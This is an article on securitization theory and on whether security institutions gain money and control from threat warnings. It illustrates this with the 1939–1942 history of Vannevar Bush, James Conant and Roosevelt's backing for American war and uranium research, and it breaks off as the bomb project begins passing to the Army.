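# Securitization of technological risk and the empowerment of security institutions

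## What securitization theory says and why it expects security institutions to gain

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Military attack is the classic case, but governments have treated migration, drugs, disease and several technologies the same way. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver introduced the term and developed it into a theory with the British scholar Barry Buzan and the Dutch scholar Jaap de Wilde. Other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the city where they worked together.

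New technologies often enter politics when scientists who fear a weapon or a pathogen, or fear that a hostile state will get it first, take the matter to their government as a question of national security. American science administrators won President Franklin Roosevelt's backing for war research in 1940, and warnings of bioterrorism led to a large funded program after 2001. AI researchers and companies have used similar language in the 2020s. A government that accepts such a warning can limit its own use of the technology, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. It can also transfer money and control to its security institutions, meaning armed forces, defense ministries, intelligence agencies and domestic security agencies. Securitization theory gives several reasons to expect that transfer.

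### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security* (1998). Scholars were then debating how broad security studies should be. Traditionalists wanted to limit the field to military and political questions, while others wanted to add the economy, society and the environment. Buzan and his colleagues answered that security is a particular type of politics that can apply to a wide range of issues.

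Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) had already supplied the central idea, which comes from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that does something as well as describing something, such as a promise, a bet or the naming of a ship. Wæver argues that calling something a security problem is a speech act. A state representative who does so moves the issue into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are needed to block the danger.

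In a hypothetical case, a chemist tells the cabinet that a hostile neighbor is close to producing a new nerve agent, that the country could not survive an attack, and that only a secret crash program can prevent one. The chemist is the securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the claim. The country is the referent object, the thing the chemist says is threatened and needs protection. The neighbor, with its nerve agent, is the threat. The cabinet is the audience, the people who must accept the claim for it to succeed. The secret program is an extraordinary measure, a step that ordinary politics would not allow. Emergency powers and bans are also extraordinary measures, so under these definitions a government can respond to a threat by prohibiting the technology.

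So far the chemist has only made a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if the cabinet accepts it. Scholars disagree about how much acceptance that takes. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, report that the 1998 book set the bar fairly low, requiring only that the argument gain enough resonance to make emergency measures defensible. They find this vague, since nobody has explained how to observe resonance. One scholar proposed looking for a change of policy, but policies change by degrees. Rita Floyd, who asks when securitization is morally permissible, uses a stricter test. According to the *Symposium introduction* to a debate on Floyd's book, the moral question arises mainly where governments use measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable. A test that looks at measures is more useful for a question about money and control,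 because a warning can win wide approval without changing any institution's budget or powers.

A single securitizing move can also have several audiences. Balzacq and colleagues cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, in which Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament. Roe distinguishes moral support from formal support, and formal support was enough in this case. Balzacq and colleagues use the term "enabling audience" for whoever ultimately empowers the actor to proceed. In wartime research, that audience may be a president and a few advisers, and the public may not learn of the work until years later.

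Some speakers are much more likely than others to succeed in securitizing an issue. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, reviews what Buzan and colleagues called facilitating conditions. One is internal to the claim, in that the speaker has to follow the accepted form by presenting a threat to survival and a way out. Another is social, since the speaker needs a position from which people will listen. A chemist may have a university chair but has no army, vote or budget. Scientists who make securitizing moves therefore tend to need a partner inside the government, who brings interests of their own.

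Wæver argues that the security label usually serves the interests of the state and its elites. They define the special right that comes with it, and power holders can always try to use the label to gain control over an issue. His main example is Cold War Eastern Europe, where Communist governments treated almost any contact with Western society as a danger to the survival of the system, which gave them grounds to suppress it. West German leaders tried to remove this excuse by accepting the existing borders and regimes for the time being, hoping that governments that felt less threatened would use the label less often. Wæver calls this desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining, and he generally prefers it. In 1989 the label stopped working because the regimes' own elites had lost confidence in it and nobody wanted to give the call to order.

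That failure is a reason not to read the theory as claiming that alarm automatically leads to emergency powers. Vuori argues that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a security policy. A government can fund a weapon without anyone calling the threat a matter of survival, or accept that survival is at stake and still do very little.

### Exception and routine

The Copenhagen account centers on a dramatic moment when someone declares a threat, an audience accepts the claim, and the rules change. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls this the logic of exception and contrasts it with a logic of routine, in which security consists of patterned practices that bureaucrats and security professionals carry out daily, often with much technology. Scholars associate the routine view with the Paris School, especially the French sociologist Didier Bigo. Bigo holds that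 security need not concern survival or urgency, and that much of it consists of mundane administrative decisions. These decisions create a sense of unease, which affirms the role of the professionals who offer protection.

*Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "field" for a social space with its own stakes, in which agencies compete for position and some expand into their neighbors' territory. Police forces took on more work abroad and armies took on more at home, while customs officers, border guards, intelligence services and private contractors did work that fell between the two. The book attributes this merging mainly to struggles among the agencies, and much less to any dramatic change in crime or violence. Bigo found that migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking had come to form a single "security continuum",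 which officials handled with the same tools. Other ways of understanding migration, for instance as a matter of social inequality, were neglected.

None of this requires an emergency, and a researcher who looked only for speeches about survival would miss two cases described in a review of the field by Balzacq and colleagues. In the first, Tugba Basaran found that ordinary laws had created the airport waiting zones where states hold travelers under conditions that look exceptional. In the second, as officials linked European databases on crime and borders, some of the people who used them gradually became security professionals, whatever their job had been before.

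A field of security professionals commonly includes academics and researchers, and according to the review, their presence is generally enough to lend scientific legitimacy to what the field produces. On this view, a scientist who advises a defense ministry about a dangerous technology is already part of the securitization process, even if the ministry rejects the advice.

Bourbeau thinks that each logic is incomplete alone. Followers of the logic of exception focus only on dramatic moments and explain little about how security arrangements last. The logic of routine treats all moments alike and explains sudden change poorly. Bourbeau also faults Bigo for tying the power to securitize too closely to official position. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, he notes that some people speak with authority without being authorized to, a description that fits scientists rather well.

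He suggests two ways in which the logics might combine. In the first, a speech act starts the process and routine practice then entrenches it, because agencies carry old habits into new situations and each decision makes the next one harder to reverse. In the second, the practices come first and a speech act later justifies them. The order affects how much responsibility scientists bear. If their warning started a program, they bear some of the credit or blame for what it became. If an agency was already doing the work and wanted a public reason for it, the scientists supplied a justification and probably changed less than they believed.

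### Humanity as the thing at stake, and danger as a risk

The chemist's claim is an example of national securitization, in which the nation is the referent object and a rival is usually the threat. Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. Their main example was the Cold War, in which each side presented itself as defending a whole way of life and treated many local conflicts as part of that struggle. Humanity securitization is a special case in which all of humanity is the referent object and the technology itself is the threat. Early campaigns against nuclear weapons often took this form.

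Buzan and Wæver conceded that when a security claim is made on behalf of all humanity, the relevant audiences are very hard to identify, and Balzacq and colleagues regard this as a weakness in the theory. No world government exists to accept the claim and fund a response, so the speaker has to persuade national governments one at a time, and each of them has rivals to think about. Nathan Sears has built a theory of why such claims fail among great powers, and Christopher Hobson and Olaf Corry have criticized the hope behind them. A threat described as universal may also not concern everyone equally. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, gives the example of suicide terrorism, which speakers often describe as a global threat although it worries some people far more than others.

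A danger can also reach the political agenda without an enemy or an emergency. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry argues that risk and security work differently, although many writers had begun to treat risk as simply the new form of security. A threat directly causes harm, like an approaching army, and the natural response is to stop it. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, like houses on a flood plain, and the natural response is to reduce exposure over many years. Corry uses "riskification" to mean treating a danger as something to reduce through long-term precaution rather than an enemy to defeat. He had climate policy in mind. IBEI's *The securitisation of climate change*, which compares Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States, similarly separates security from risk, and also distinguishes territorial, individual and planetary referent objects.

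Asteroid deflection shows how much can depend on the way officials describe a technology. In 2022, NASA crashed a probe into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit, showing that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's path. Officials could describe the same hardware in quite different terms.

Suppose a general tells a legislature that a rival could use deflection to steer an asteroid toward an enemy. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could push one toward it. The nation is now the referent object and the rival is the threat. The legislature would want intelligence agencies to find out what the rival is doing and the armed forces to develop a matching capability. Orbital data that astronomers used to publish might become secret. The general is unlikely to recommend that the country give up deflection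 while the rival keeps it.

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in eight years, and describe deflecting it as protecting humanity. The United Nations and national space agencies seem like the right bodies to respond. The measures could still be extraordinary. If a probe were too weak and governments turned to a nuclear explosion, they would have to set aside the 1963 treaty that bans such explosions in space and get the device from a military stockpile. A claim made for all of humanity can therefore give national armed forces a central role, simply because they own the device.

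If nobody has found an asteroid on a collision course, asteroids can also be treated as a risk to manage. Civilian scientists and emergency planners can survey the sky, publish a catalog, estimate the odds of an impact, occasionally test a deflection method, and prepare for evacuations, all with modest, steady funding. The United States does roughly this through an office inside NASA, although the office has "Planetary Defense" in its name. But patient precaution rarely attracts much money or attention, which is why people with a warning use the language of security.

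### Why the armed forces and intelligence agencies are well placed

Wæver cites an argument by Richard Moss, who studied proposals to treat environmental damage as a security threat. Moss pointed out that countries empower military and intelligence institutions to repel organized violence from outside, and that calling something a security threat encourages the same centralized response whether or not it suits the problem. Several features of these institutions help explain why they are given the task.

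One advantage security institutions have is existing money. A defense ministry has a large budget, laboratories, contractors and people who know how to spend quickly, whereas a new civilian regulator has to wait for a law and an appropriation. Another advantage is secrecy. If the danger involves knowledge that a rival could copy, a government will look for an organization that can keep it secret, and outsiders then find it hard to challenge decisions based on classified information. Security institutions also habitually look for an enemy. Wæver writes that the field of security grew up around contests between opposing wills, and that people who work with the concept tend to see threats as coming from outside the state's borders. They pay less attention to harm that the state itself is causing. He also draws on the military theorist Clausewitz to argue that once people treat a contest as a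 test of survival, the first logic on each side is to commit everything. That makes unilateral limits hard to argue for.

Security institutions can also seek new roles themselves. Wæver noticed that in the 1980s security establishments distrusted the idea of "nonmilitary" threats because it implied that armies were taking too large a share of resources. After 1989, as the Soviet threat faded, they became more receptive to environmental security as a way to stay relevant.

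Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, saw this happening in Washington. Congress had just adopted a $200 million proposal by Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. Deudney published his objections in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He made three main claims.

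He argued that thinking of environmental damage as a threat to national security is analytically misleading, since the two have little in common. War is intentional, while pollution is mostly a side effect of other activities, and its perpetrators and victims often live in the same country. Military organizations are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, and their staff train to kill and destroy, whereas environmental repair involves nearly everyone, from farmers to factory designers, and calls for stewardship.

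Campaigners wanted to draw on the urgency and willingness to sacrifice that people feel about national security, but Deudney thought those feelings come with nationalism. Americans might come to resent deforestation in Brazil more than their own. He also argued that urgency fades, because a public mobilized for a crisis soon wants it to end. He added that crash programs are often bad, citing the failed American effort to produce synthetic fuels in the 1970s.

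Finally, he argued that environmental damage was unlikely to cause wars between states. Countries can buy most resources more cheaply than they can conquer them, and industry keeps finding substitutes for scarce materials. Countries that share a river tend to build dams that each side could destroy, which gives both a reason to keep the peace. He added that such wars could become more likely if governments started to think of the environment in military terms.

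Deudney's case applies only partly to technology. A rival building a weapon acts with intent, so the language of national security fits nerve gas better than soil erosion. But the point about intention still applies where the main danger is an accident or comes from the government's own program. A laboratory leak harms people without anyone intending it, and an agency set up to watch foreigners is poorly suited to noticing one at home.

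Most writing on securitization explains how security institutions could gain and warns about it, but rarely measures how often they do. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) cautions that talk of climate security may lend legitimacy to larger military budgets and activities while doing nothing about the causes of climate change. Oels reports that earlier studies of climate security found alarming rhetoric with negligible effect on policy, but also presents newer studies, in the tradition of the philosopher Michel Foucault, that do find a change in international climate policy. The disagreement is partly about method, because researchers who look for altered routines will find more evidence of change than those who look for emergency measures, which are few.

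### The dispute over HIV/AIDS

AIDS is a harder test, because governments did respond to it on a large scale. In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council held a meeting on AIDS in Africa, its first on a health issue, and that July it passed Resolution 1308 on AIDS and peacekeeping. Advocates argued that the epidemic was depleting armies and could cause states to collapse.

Stefan Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006) describes a dilemma. Calling AIDS a security issue could bring attention and resources that the sick badly needed, but it could also shift the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first because security depends on them, and help for other countries would come to depend on narrow national interest. Portraying the disease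 as an overwhelming threat would also undo years of work to reduce fear of people who carry it. Elbe did not think securitization theory could resolve the dilemma, but he hoped that people who knew of the dangers could at least reduce them.

Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton, in *HIV/AIDS and Securitization Theory* (2013), question whether AIDS was ever fully securitized. They found that acceptance varied considerably between audiences, and they treat securitization as a matter of degree, with AIDS as a partial case. Many scholars had treated the Security Council meeting as proof that the securitization succeeded. If McInnes and Rushton are right, AIDS cannot show what a complete securitization would do.

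The way later AIDS funding was distributed supports their doubts. The largest program to follow was the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which George W. Bush announced in 2003 as "a work of mercy". The State Department coordinated it, and most of the funds went through health and development agencies, with a small part going to the Defense Department for its work with foreign armies. Security arguments may have helped to win the funding, but security institutions did not end up controlling it. On this point Elbe's fear looks exaggerated, at least for the United States.

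Security institutions can gain control over information even where they gain hardly any money. Feldbaume (2009), in *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, traced the link between the disease and national security from 1985 to 2007, using 27 interviews and a broad literature review. He found that intelligence agencies' interest in the epidemic had led to public health data being classified, and that health and security officials wanted different things. He also found clear benefits where policymakers framed AIDS as a direct threat to the nation and gave it priority, with Uganda and Thailand as early examples. Those benefits are hard to credit to the framing alone, since the same governments also chose to make the disease a priority.

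### Four questions for every case

The AIDS dispute lasted so long partly because people used "securitized" to cover several outcomes that can occur without one another. Four plainer questions can be used to distinguish them.

To tell whether security institutions gained money from a new warning, researchers have to compare their funding with that of civilian bodies, and with what each was already receiving, because a defense ministry that grows at its usual rate has not gained from the warning. Researchers also have to trace the funds past the first recipient, since an army can pay for research that a university carries out.

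Scientists may sit on a committee, run a laboratory and brief a president, and still have no say over whether anyone uses what they build. The institution that decides is the one with the power to start, stop or redirect the work, and that power can pass to a different institution some years after the funding does.

Classification rules, security clearances and limits on publication determine who can check claims about a threat. An agency that controls both the evidence for a threat and the budget for meeting it is in a very strong position, and its critics may not know enough to object.

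Restraint is a binding limit that a state accepts on its own development or use of a technology. Export controls, sanctions and sabotage don't count, however severe, because they target rivals. A promise that an official can quietly drop doesn't count either.

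## How Bush and Conant won a president's backing for war research, 1939–1941

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The resulting chain reaction could power an engine or, if it ran fast enough, a bomb. Over the next three years, two groups of scientists in the United States warned President Franklin Roosevelt about Germany and the war. The first group, mostly refugee physicists, got a committee and $6,000. The second, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush with the chemist James Conant as a close ally, got a new federal agency with its own money and the authority to develop weapons.

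### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Smyth (1945) wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the bomb project, that American-born physicists were so unused to military applications of their science that they hardly knew how to begin. The early initiative came from a small group of foreign-born colleagues centered on Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, and including Enrico Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller.

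Before seeking money, they asked leading physicists in the spring of 1939 to stop publishing on fission. The Americans and the British agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and papers kept appearing for about another year, until a committee of American scientists began screening articles with the voluntary help of journal editors. The secrecy restricted publication but did not limit a country's own research. Scientists were thus controlling information about fission before any security agency required it.

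Getting the government's attention was harder. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives. They expressed interest and asked to hear of any progress. According to EBSCO's *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, Szilard thought he lacked the connections to do better, so he turned to Albert Einstein. Einstein first wrote to the Belgian ambassador, whom he knew, but nothing came of it. Then the economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, agreed to carry a letter to the White House. The National Archives, which holds the original *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), describes it as a joint work of Einstein, Szilard and Sachs. Einstein dated it August 2, but the outbreak of war delayed Sachs, who delivered it on October 11.

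Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is surprisingly mild. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprints it in full in *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein thought scientists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium soon, but called bombs "conceivable—though much less certain". He wrote that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore and help university laboratories raise money from private donors. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he reported that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He added that the son of a senior German official had a post at a Berlin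 institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work.

Einstein's letter was only a partial securitizing move. Readers could infer that Germany threatened the United States, but Einstein never claimed that survival was at stake, and the measure he proposed, a go-between who would ask private donors for money, was hardly extraordinary. He also didn't propose any limit on the technology. He wrote because he feared a German bomb, and later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, "I would have never lifted a finger."

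Roosevelt responded by creating an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the other two official members were ordnance officers, one from the Army and one from the Navy. According to *The Academy in World War II*, a National Academies Press history, Roosevelt relied on scientists already in government because he wanted strict secrecy and there was little confidence between his administration and the scientific community. On November 1, 1939, the committee reported that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments.

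A memorandum of February 1940 records the first money, $6,000 from the Army and Navy. Nine months later the physicists had spent only about half of it. In April 1940 the committee considered a report that a large section of a Berlin institute was working on uranium, but it still made no definite recommendation. Roosevelt had plainly listened to the warning, but if securitization is judged by the measures taken, it had barely begun. The armed forces held two of the committee's three seats, but they had not gained from it either, since they were paying for the work out of their own budgets.

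### Ten minutes with Roosevelt

Bush's standing was different from Szilard's. He had been vice president and dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January 1939 he moved to Washington to head the Carnegie Institution, a private research organization a few blocks from the White House. Later that year he became chairman of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian agency that did research on flight for the armed services.

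Bush also had a grievance from the First World War. He had developed a magnetic submarine detector, but poor coordination kept it from being used effectively. He concluded that there had been a "complete lack of proper liaison" between soldiers and civilians in weapons development (quoted in Wiesner, *Vannevar Bush*, 1979). By 1940 he thought little had improved. The Army's General Staff had halved its research allocations in 1936 because it believed the Army's weapons were good enough. When Bush made inquiries, he found that officers had little idea what science could offer in a war, and that scientists had no idea what officers needed.

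Bush's closest allies were Conant, the president of Harvard; Karl Compton, the president of MIT; Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology; and Frank Jewett, the head of both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy already existed to advise the government, and some of its members later wondered why Bush had gone around it. Jewett himself thought it was the wrong body because it could answer questions when a department asked, like "a doctor waiting for clients", but could not start research on its own judgment or pay for it in advance. Bush's own reasons were that the new organization would need large sums of money and had to report directly to the president so that it could deal with the armed forces as an independent agency. Its model was NACA, which had civilian direction and could sign contracts with universities and companies.

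Bush reached Roosevelt through Frederic Delano, the president's uncle and a Carnegie trustee. According to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 8* (2015), this contact led to a preparatory meeting with Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, who liked Bush and his plan. *The Manhattan Project*, F. G. Gosling's history for the Department of Energy, adds that Bush cleared the plan with the armed forces and the government's science agencies before he saw the president.

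Hopkins took Bush in to see Roosevelt at about 4:30 in the afternoon of June 12, 1940. France was collapsing and the Germans were about to take Paris. Bush had brought a one-page proposal and expected tough questions, but after about ten minutes Roosevelt told him to write "OK, FDR" on it. Bush's institution, now called Carnegie Science, says the page had six bullet points, while Wiesner describes four short paragraphs.

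Bush had asked an aide to draft an act of Congress, but Roosevelt thought he could act faster without Congress. On June 27 the Council of National Defense, a group of cabinet secretaries that the administration had revived the month before, issued an order creating the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Roosevelt had already appointed Bush as chairman, in a letter that Bush wrote for him.

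Some people protested that this was an "end run", a football play in which the runner goes around the defenders. They said that a small company of scientists and engineers had grabbed the authority and money for new weapons. Bush agreed in his memoirs thirty years later: "That, in fact, is exactly what it was." He argued that no other way would have been fast or large enough, and that the organization might have lost its independence if it had worked through established channels.

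Bush's securitizing move had an unusually small audience. He needed the president's support, and he needed Hopkins to reach the president. Congress had no vote on the plan, and most Americans still knew the war only from the newspapers. The ten-minute meeting may make Bush seem more persuasive than he was, because Roosevelt probably already wanted the kind of ready-made organization Bush offered. Roosevelt had been watching France fall for a month, and the revival of the Council of National Defense suggests that his administration was already preparing for war.

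The physicists had approached Roosevelt eight months earlier about a more frightening weapon and won much less support. Bush had a better position, a sponsor inside the White House and better timing, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The fall of France probably made Roosevelt ready to act, and he gave Bush the job because of Bush's standing.

### Who ran the new agencies

The NDRC had eight members, six of them civilians. Bush was chairman. Tolman took charge of armor and ordnance, Conant of bombs, fuels, gases and chemical problems, Jewett of communications and transportation, and Compton of detection and instruments. Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents, dealt with inventions. Brigadier General George Strong represented the Army, and Rear Admiral Harold Bowen represented the Navy.

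The money first came from the president's discretionary funds. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, put spending at $6.2 million in the first year and $39.6 million in the second, by which time Congress was appropriating the money. Bush and his colleagues chose to pay universities and companies to do the research in their own laboratories rather than build large government ones. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date, but could choose its own method. The NDRC paid costs plus an allowance for overhead, initially 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for companies.

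The NDRC placed more than 200 of these contracts in its first year. By October 1941 the work had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Most of the money therefore went from a civilian agency to civilian laboratories, and very little went to expanding the armed forces' own research establishments.

Contractors could also refuse the NDRC's terms, and several companies would not sign the first version of the contract, which let the NDRC alone decide who would own any invention. After long negotiations, the NDRC gave contractors the first right to patent what they invented and kept a free license for military use. Roosevelt had taken the unusual step of creating the agency without Congress, but it still had to bargain for research much as any other customer would.

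Military need set the NDRC's research agenda. Bush first asked the Army and Navy for lists of projects they wanted. Later proposals could also come from the NDRC's own sections or from an allied government. A section wrote a plan with a likely contractor, cost and duration, the committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Gross and Sampat fairly call the resulting priorities "demand-driven", but Wiesner notes that the civilians often pursued weapons research that military leaders doubted.

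Submarine detection shows how civilian scientists could gain responsibility for military research. The Navy asked the National Academy for an impartial review of its equipment. In January 1941 the reviewers reported that the devices were unreliable and that the Navy had done far too little basic research since the First World War. On the advice of Bush and Jewett, the Navy then gave responsibility for the research to Jewett's division of the NDRC.

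Radar research grew even faster. In the fall of 1940 a British scientific mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube powerful enough to make radar work at short wavelengths. The NDRC decided to set up a laboratory at MIT to develop it, and scientists started work there in November, months before anyone signed the contract. By February 1941 the Army was asking them for experimental sets to install in aircraft.

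The NDRC's main weakness was that it did only research, leaving engineering development and production to the Army and Navy, and development lagged badly. It also had no way to coordinate its work with theirs and no responsibility for military medicine. Bush lobbied for a stronger organization, and on June 28, 1941, Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) with Bush as director. Conant took over the NDRC, which became part of the new office alongside a committee on medical research.

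Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941) placed the director under the president's direct supervision. He could review the research programs of the War and Navy departments and advise them on how their work fitted into the overall effort, but his own research was to supplement theirs. The Army and the Navy again had one officer each on the NDRC. *The Manhattan Project* notes that Bush could now invoke the prestige of the White House when he dealt with other agencies.

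Roosevelt based the order on the "unlimited national emergency" he had declared a month earlier, before the country was at war. This is close to what securitization theory describes, since a declaration of emergency made a new kind of body possible. But the measure itself was moderate. Congress funded the OSRD through ordinary appropriations. Under the stricter test, a measure must be one that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, and an agency that hires university laboratories would probably not qualify.

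### Uranium under the NDRC

When Roosevelt set up the NDRC, he placed the Uranium Committee under Bush. Bush soon removed its military members and, for security reasons, barred foreign-born scientists from membership, according to the Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush*. This excluded the refugees whose warning to Roosevelt had led to the committee's creation. One member still often consulted Wigner and Teller, and by the summer of 1941 Fermi and Szilard were sitting on technical subsections.

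Smyth records that the Army and Navy supplied the initial funds for uranium research even after the NDRC took it over. The Energy Department presents the takeover as freeing the research from dependence on military money, but at first this was true only in principle. The first contract, for $40,000, went to Columbia in November 1940. A year later the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at MIT alone had a budget of several million dollars.

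The small sums reflected doubts about the work. Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, splits easily, and it makes up about 0.7 percent of the natural metal. A bomb would need it in fairly pure form, and nobody knew how to separate it in quantity. At least two members of the NDRC questioned whether the agency should be paying for the work. They reasoned that its job was weapons, that atomic power might one day drive ships and submarines but was many years off, and that the country needed its best physicists for more urgent problems.

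In the spring of 1941 Briggs asked for an impartial review, and Jewett appointed a committee of the National Academy under the physicist Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. In May the committee recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but warned that military uses were probably years away. The NDRC approved another $267,000 in July. Bush wanted a second opinion that paid more attention to engineering, but the report he received on July 11 disappointed him.

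A few days later Bush and Conant saw a draft report from the MAUD group, which the British government had set up in the spring of 1940 to study whether a nuclear weapon was possible. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the group had concluded that a large enough mass of sufficiently pure uranium-235 would sustain fission even with fast neutrons. A bomb needs fast neutrons because with slow ones it would blow itself apart before it finished reacting. Much of the reasoning came from Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists working in Britain, so officials again acted on an argument from émigrés.

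Bush and Conant then wanted a third review. The American reviewers did not see the MAUD report, so Smyth treats the two assessments as independent. They were not entirely separate, since Mark Oliphant, a physicist based in Britain, had visited the United States that summer and prompted informal discussions among American scientists. But the two teams worked mainly from their own calculations and data, and their agreement on the essential point was much better evidence than anything Einstein could offer in 1939.

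Conant discussed uranium with Arthur Compton and the physicist Ernest Lawrence in September 1941, at the University of Chicago's fiftieth-anniversary celebration. Smyth reports that they generally agreed the program should go faster, and several people gave Bush the same advice.

### The decision of October 9, 1941

Without waiting for the third review, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on October 9. He summarized the British findings, discussed the cost and duration of a bomb project, and stressed how uncertain the predictions were. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development, but not to start production without further permission. Roosevelt also allowed Bush to ask the Army what construction would involve, said he could find the money, and wanted a full exchange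 of information with the British.

Roosevelt also restricted policy discussions to himself, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. Five months later, in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), Bush confirmed that this group still handled general policy and international relations. The restriction gave two science administrators a part in one of the most secret decisions of the war while excluding the Uranium Committee, which knew far more about fission.

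Roosevelt barred Bush from starting production because he did not yet know whether a bomb would work or what it would cost, not out of restraint. He could lift the ban whenever he liked.

Compton's committee reported on November 6. It estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a wide range because so little could yet be measured, and that separating enough material would cost $50 million to $100 million. The report was less optimistic than the British but confirmed their main conclusion. Bush sent it to Roosevelt on November 27 and moved the uranium work out of the NDRC and directly under the OSRD. On December 6, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Conant announced the reorganization and an "all out" effort to the scientists in charge. Roosevelt did not reply in writing until January 19, 1942, when he returned the November report with a handwritten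 "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

Conant explained the new policy to the scientists on December 18. According to Smyth, he emphasized that only the military value of atomic bombs justified such an effort, and that everyone had to concentrate on developing one. This excluded civilian uses from the program, at least for the duration of the war. Their place had been unsettled since 1939, when Einstein first presented uranium as a source of energy and the Uranium Committee's first report covered power as well as bombs. In May 1942, nobody yet knew whether the bomb would be decisive or would only supplement other weapons. Conant argued that a decisive bomb would justify practically unlimited money and effort, but that the case for a supplementary one was much weaker.

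### How well the theory fits

Bush and Conant made an ordinary national securitization argument, that Germany threatened the nation and better weapons were the answer. Bush believed there would probably have been no war if the country had kept up with military technology ten years earlier. He saw the danger in weapons that Americans lacked, so his warnings were never likely to lead to limits on American weapons.

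American technical progress also made the German threat seem greater. In June 1942 Bush, Conant and an Army general told the president that if four ways of producing bomb material all looked workable to competent American scientists, the enemy could surely succeed too, given enough time. They could argue this without knowing much about the German program, and an actual German failure would have been very hard to detect.

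The theory is less accurate about who would benefit. The armed forces had less of their usual advantage in 1940, because the American Army had cut its research and the best laboratories belonged to universities and companies. Scientists had also shown, in their handling of fission papers, that they could keep secrets. Bush could therefore argue for civilian control by pointing to the weakness of military research. The military gained new weapons and a say in what the scientists worked on, but the first new money and authority went to civilians.

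This distinction matters for control, because Bush could overrule a skeptical admiral about a research project in 1941, which a scientist on the Navy's payroll could not have done. A follower of Didier Bigo, who locates security in the daily work of professionals, might still find the distinction too neat, because most of the country's leading physicists now spent their days on military problems, under secrecy rules, for military users. On that view, they had joined the security field even though they wore no uniforms.

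Bush's authority, however, was limited to research. At a meeting of the policy group on December 16, 1941, the members made clear that international relations were the president's business and that Bush's role in them was only technical liaison. Bush also proposed at the meeting that the Army take over the bomb project once full-scale construction began, and the Army did so within eighteen months.

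## How control of the atomic bomb passed from scientists to the Army, 1942–1946

On March 9, 1942, Bush reported to Roosevelt that he thought the bomb project could be complete in 1944, and suggested that the Army join in the summer of 1942 to build the full-scale plants. Roosevelt replied two days later (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). He wanted the work to move fast, and had "no objection to turning over future progress to the War Department" as long as Bush was certain that the department had made adequate provision for "absolute secrecy".

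Roosevelt's note left open who would decide how to use the bomb, and who could stop the project once the Army was running it.

### The handover, step by step

In May 1942 Conant counted five ways of making bomb material that looked about equally likely to succeed. Taking all five to production would require $500 million, while the uranium contracts of Bush's agency, the OSRD, had totaled about $2 million in March. On June 13 Bush and Conant recommended a large expansion, and Roosevelt approved it a few days later.

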